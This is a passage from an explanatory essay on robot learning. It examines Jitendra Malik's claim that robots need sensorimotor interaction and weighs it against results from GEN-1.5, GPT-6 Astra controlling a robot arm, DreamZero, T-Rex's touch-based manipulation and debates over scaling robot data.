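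Generalist AI built that store of skill differently from Google. It describes its models as "trained from the ground up on physical experience", and it trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months on activities recorded in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere. The model seems to produce new movements. After training it further on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the team handed it a dustpan, and it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. The team searched nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes and found nothing very similar, though they searched by written description and could have missed a similar movement with a different label. If the result holds, GEN-1.5 can produce new movements where RT-2 could not, and a large body of physical data seems to have made the difference.

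This is good evidence for Malik's emphasis on sensorimotor experience, but weaker evidence for his picture of a child learning by experiment, because much of the experience came from the company's recordings of people's movements.

Other groups have reported similar abilities. *Behavior Prompting Policy* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed specifically to turn one human demonstration into robot actions. Skild AI says that its S1 model can follow a video of a task that was not in its training data and lasts up to ten minutes, and that rival systems mostly handle short or familiar tasks. Paxton thinks the results together show that the approach scales, but says that the ability does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it did in LLMs, and that developers often have to train for it. Generalist AI, by contrast, reports that GEN-1.5's ability to learn from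 one example surprised its developers.

Fu (2026), in the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, says that robots "do not yet benefit from the same scaling paradigm" as language and vision models because robot data is expensive. Generalist AI's measurements, by contrast, kept improving for as long as training continued. Both can be right if the obstacle is the price of the data, which is close to what Malik said in 2024 about the lack of "big data" in robotics.

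### General-purpose models as robot controllers

A harder case for Malik would be a model that controls a robot well without any training for robotics. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) gave an early hint of this when it found that LLMs could continue number sequences they had not been trained on. When the numbers recorded a robot's state over time, continuing the sequence could complete a simple motion.

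*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests much closer to real work. Toropov wrote for Toloka, a company that sells datasets to AI developers, and used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to control a two-armed robot. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder one, it had to pick out a named object from three and put it into the correct one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

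Toropov used Astra in several ways. In the first, it wrote a conventional program that detected the objects, built a three-dimensional model of the scene and planned the arm's path. This program had a success rate of 60% on the easier test and 30% on the harder one. It was good at finding the right object but nearly always failed with unusual shapes such as clamps, because a conventional program has to provide for every case in advance. In another version, Astra directed the arm's movements itself, using the camera images, and had a success rate of 90% on the harder test.

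The 90% and 30% success rates both come from the same model used in two different ways, so the 30% is not the score of a program that engineers had refined for years. If the robot attempted each scene once, it succeeded in 18 of the 20 scenes with one method and 6 with the other. That gap is too large to be luck, but 20 scenes in one laboratory are weak evidence of how the robot would perform with other rooms, objects or tasks.

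Astra did worst when it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements using text descriptions, scoring 25% on the easier test. This fits Malik's view that a description is a poor substitute for looking, although the set-ups also differed in which movements Astra could make.

The 90% result challenges the interaction claim more directly than RT-2 did. RT-2 needed 17 months of recordings from the kind of robot it controlled. Toropov set out to avoid collecting such data, and Astra still moved objects successfully. An existing controller accepted a position or speed for the gripper and moved the arm accordingly, but that controller was ordinary engineering, so it does not show that the model needed bodily experience of its own.

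The tasks were also easy by a toddler's standards. Picking up an object and dropping it into a container takes good aim and a reasonable grip, but little of the feel for force and contact needed to fold a towel or turn a tight lid. Astra was slow enough that Toropov had to adjust the system for the delay, and each attempt cost about $5.

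## Malik's later statements and the points still in dispute

Malik does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to RT-2 or to the evidence that text teaches LLMs about the physical world, but his talks, posts and papers since 2023 show how much of the challenge he accepts. In April 2023 he sat on a panel about whether computer vision and robotics are open to "ChatGPTification". Purdue University published the panel's questions but not his answers (*PEDLS Jitendra Malik*, 2023). The questions included whether language models had pulled ahead for "intrinsic reasons" and whether robotics could use their methods.

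Malik, by then also a vice-president at Amazon, gave a clearer account in February 2026, in the abstract of a talk at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote that humanoid robots could already walk in a variety of challenging environments, and that the biggest challenges now lay in manipulation, especially with multi-fingered hands, which requires vision, touch and proprioception. He called imitating what a camera sees "essential" but not sufficient, because a robot must also account for the forces involved when it touches something.

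### The June 2026 post and the replies

On 5 June 2026 Malik put this view more bluntly in a post. He wrote that work on VLMs and VLAs was "fine", but "the real action is at the sensorimotor level", in contact, force, touch and proprioception.

"Fine" is much more favorable than "castles in the air", and a critic could say that Malik has changed his standard from perception and action to touch. That criticism is only partly fair, because the child-development paper he relied on in 2020 already recommended using several senses at once, and RT-2 did badly at wiping and folding, which depend heavily on contact.

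Yann LeCun agreed with the post and declared VLAs dead, and the AI researcher Shane Gu also supported it. But LeCun favours a different remedy. *具身智能的“大平行理论”会成真吗？* (Xia and Wong, 2026), by two technology investors, describes him as a long-time advocate of models that predict how a compact, abstract description of a scene will change, leaving out irrelevant details. Someone can favour such models without thinking that touch is the main thing missing. LeCun's verdict on VLAs also looks premature, since the touch system that Malik's own group published that month is an extended VLA.

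Chris Paxton replied that long-term spatial memory is the harder problem. A robot that tidies a house has to remember what it left in another room, but GEN-1.5, for example, retains only the last 30 seconds. Malik's group has worked on a related problem, getting a robot to find a television or a potted plant in an unfamiliar rental home, but Malik still ranks manipulation as harder. The two rankings may reflect different jobs, since a robot on an assembly line needs dexterity more than long-term spatial memory.

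### Next-word prediction for a walking robot

Ten months after the Purdue panel, Malik and Darrell were among the authors of a paper that applied the language-model training method to a body. Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*, treated a recording of a walking robot as a kind of sentence:

o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T

Each o is a set of sensor readings, such as joint positions, and each a is a set of motor commands. The network sees the sequence so far and predicts the next readings and commands. Since these are numbers and not words, training minimises the average squared error

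L = (1/K) Σ (t̂ₖ − tₖ)²

where tₖ is the item that actually came next and t̂ₖ is the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, this amounts to making the actual next item as probable as possible, which is also how an LLM learns. When the robot walks, it carries out the predicted command, throws away the predicted readings and feeds the real ones back in.

The best training data came from a simulated robot with an existing controller. It made 10,000 ten-second walks, about 27 hours in total, with every command recorded. Radosavovic and colleagues added 20,000 simulated walks from the manufacturer's controller, about 1,000 motion-capture recordings of people, and YouTube videos from which software had estimated people's movements. These sources lacked usable motor commands, so the team put a placeholder in place of each command and did not score the network on it.

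The resulting model controlled Digit, a humanoid 1.6 metres tall, for a week in San Francisco. Digit walked on concrete, asphalt, tiled plazas and dirt roads, though the model had no training in the real world. In simulation, the model followed the requested path more accurately than the controller that had produced its best data. Adding the recordings that lacked commands to the training data consistently improved the model.

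It could also walk backwards, although none of the recordings with commands showed that. The team presented this as a new skill, but the manufacturer's controller had walked backwards in some of its simulations. The model had therefore probably been trained on the matching sensor readings and only had to infer the commands.

Malik evidently accepts predicting the next item in a sequence but objects when the sequence contains only words. The paper does not show that prediction can replace learning by trial and error, because the controller that produced its best data had itself learned by trial and error, from billions of simulated samples. In 2026 Malik still called such learning in simulation one of his group's "workhorse technologies".

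### Is watching enough, or must the learner act?

World action models provide the strongest case for learning by watching. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) explains that, unlike a conventional VLA, a world action model predicts what the robot will observe next as well as what it should do. Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, is one of the main advocates of these models. He predicts that robotics will follow the path of LLMs, and he calls this the "Great Parallel". A model would first learn how the world behaves from a very large body of data, and further training would then tie that knowledge to action.

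Fan helped lead the team behind DreamZero, a world action model. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that a VLA inherits knowledge of what to do, but not how to do it, from captioned pictures. A VLA can't untie a shoelace, for example, unless its robot data included that skill. Video contains much more information about how things move.

DreamZero splits the problem in two:

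p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor is a prediction of the video the camera will record if the task goes well. The second is the probability of each possible set of movements, given that video. One network of 14 billion parameters learns both together. It starts as a video generator trained on web video, so it mainly has to learn what its robot looks like in motion and which commands produce that motion. It plans 1.6 seconds at a time, and real camera images then replace the predicted ones, which stops small errors from accumulating.

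Ye and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people steering a two-armed robot by remote control, and trained a separate version on public data from a one-armed robot. The table compares the model's average progress through each task, with credit for partial completion, to that of the best competing VLA.

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, tasks seen in training | 62.2% | 27.4% |
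| Two arms, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% |

The VLAs on the two-armed robot had also been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data, which makes DreamZero's lead more impressive. The reported twofold gain holds for that robot but not for the one-armed robot, on which DreamZero fully completed only 22.5% of the new tasks, against 12.5% for the best VLA. Most of the two-armed robot's failures began with a bad video prediction, which the robot then followed closely.

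Another experiment tested watching more directly, using video without any motor commands. Twelve minutes of video of people doing nine new tasks raised DreamZero's average progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. With standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points, the gain is only about 1.2 times its standard error if the two measurements are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Xia and Wong report a larger effect that the Stanford roboticist Chelsea Finn presented in 2026. In that work, human video nearly doubled success in situations the robot had never encountered, but only once the robot data was diverse enough.

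It is also unclear whether world models will keep their advantage over VLAs. According to Xia and Wong, Physical Intelligence once bet that world models would far outperform VLAs at new tasks. They did at first, but the company's own VLA caught up when it got more data.

Malik is closer to Fan on this than his post suggests. Both co-wrote *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a robot world model learned from human videos. But Malik thinks such videos leave out forces, as another paper from his group shows. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary video clips into movements for a robot hand. The method first reconstructs the person's hand and the object in three dimensions. The reconstruction contains no forces, so a physics simulator tries out many movements of the robot hand to find ones that make the object follow the same path. This worked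 for 71% of 655 reconstructed clips, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. The team also ran ten of the movements on real robot hands, including whisking, pouring and hammering.

So the robot watches a person and then practises in simulation. This supports Malik's view that watching is not sufficient, but it requires much less of the learner than a child's years of play. DreamZero requires even less, since people steered the robot with commands in all of its recordings. The interaction claim still holds in a modest form. Someone or something has to act and record the result, though not necessarily the machine that learns from it.

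### Does dexterity need touch?

Malik's group has also tested whether robots do better when they can feel what they are holding. In *ViTacFormer*, Heng, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave a pair of robot hands 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks: fitting a peg into a hole with half a millimetre to spare, unscrewing a cap, wiping ink off a vase and turning the pages of a book. Two existing learning methods did better with readings from fingertip sensors. The team's own system predicts what the fingertips will feel next and uses that prediction to choose a movement. It beat the earlier methods by about 50%, though with only ten attempts at each task.

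In June 2026, *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu et al., 2026), whose authors include Malik, Darrell, Fan and Goldberg, reported a larger test. The researchers started with a model that had learned from 22,889 hours of first-person video, with people's hand movements converted for a robot. They then trained it on 100 hours of robot recordings that included touch, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each task.

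Touch readings change much faster than a large vision model can respond, so T-Rex splits its planning between two parts. It plans 16 movements at a time, starting with random numbers and refining them in ten steps. The part that uses vision does the first six steps once. A smaller part does the last four using fingertip readings, and repeats them with fresh readings after every four movements. This lets the robot correct its grip without waiting for a new visual plan.

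The team tried 12 delicate tasks, 16 times each, with partial credit for tasks that had several stages.

| System | Uses touch | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T-Rex | Yes | 65% |
| EgoScale | No | 35% |
| π0.5 | No | 17% |
| Tactile-VLA | Yes | 15% |
| π0.5 with touch added | Yes | 6% |
| RDP | Yes | 6% |
| ViTacFormer | Yes | 3% |

T-Rex scored 75% at transferring an egg, compared with 44% for EgoScale, and 47% at opening a lock, compared with 19%. Touch may not explain the whole lead. EgoScale had similar training on human video but not the 100 hours of robot recordings, which would probably have helped even without the touch readings.

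The lower rows don't fit well with the view that touch matters most. EgoScale, which was trained on a great deal of human video and had no touch sensing, beat every system with touch except T-Rex. ViTacFormer had almost solved its own four tasks in 2025, but it was trained from scratch on each task and nearly always failed here. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, performed worse when the team gave it force readings and the robot's own state. A model that has never been trained on such signals may learn little about them from 100 demonstrations, and they may mostly interfere with its performance.

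Vision may also achieve more than Malik expects. Ye and colleagues concede that DreamZero struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, but they cite another 2026 study in which world action models showed promise on tasks with millimetre tolerances.

Touch probably helps with delicate work, but these results do not show that dexterity is impossible without it. Recordings with touch made up less than half a percent of the hours of data in T-Rex's first two stages of training. If that is enough, touch is an important addition to what a robot learns from video, but hardly a replacement for it.

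### Will more robot data close the gap?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, has described a "100,000-year data gap" between robotics and large language and vision models. In May 2025 he moderated a debate in Atlanta on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the debate.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said that physics provides clean models for controlled environments, but "the moment we step outside, those assumptions collapse". Tedrake described a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples that varied in size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

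Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models and first principles. Kaelbling warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't", which is serious when a failure could injure someone. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Park thought known principles of motion and force contain information that data alone cannot fully capture. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine the two approaches.

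The sides did not disagree very much. Tedrake himself said that robots would probably need both, and that transferring large language models directly to robots would not be enough without sensors for force, motion and touch. Rus's group records muscle movements and fingertip pressure while volunteers cook. Malik could accept much of the argument for data if it refers to data of this kind.

The amount of data needed is still daunting. Xia and Wong report that Generalist AI has collected 500,000 hours of physical interaction, or about 57 years, and that another company, Rhoda, trains on several hundred million hours of web video, or tens of thousands of years. Rhoda's total begins to approach Goldberg's figure, but only if hours of video are counted along with hours of physical interaction. Much web video is also useless for learning to handle objects. When Paliwal and colleagues sampled 2,000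 clips from a collection already filtered for hands interacting with objects, they judged that at most 107 were directly relevant.

More varied recordings can also improve the data. DreamZero made 50% progress on simple tasks after training on 500 hours of varied recordings, but only 33% after training on 500 hours of repetitive ones.

Engineering can also produce large gains without new data. Paliwal and colleagues raised the success rate from 25% to 66% by briefly holding the simulated object still so that the robot hand could adjust its grip before the movement began. But in Toropov's harder test, a conventional program did poorly, and GPT-6 Astra did far better by directing the arm itself.

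Goldberg returned to the subject at the same conference in 2026. 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* suggested that the answer to "data or engineering" may be both. Malik's plan already combines them. He wants to get around the data shortage by reconstructing what people do on video and using a simulator, whose physics engineers wrote, as the robot's "pre-trained world model". Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators only approximate the real world, which limits how well a robot can learn from them.
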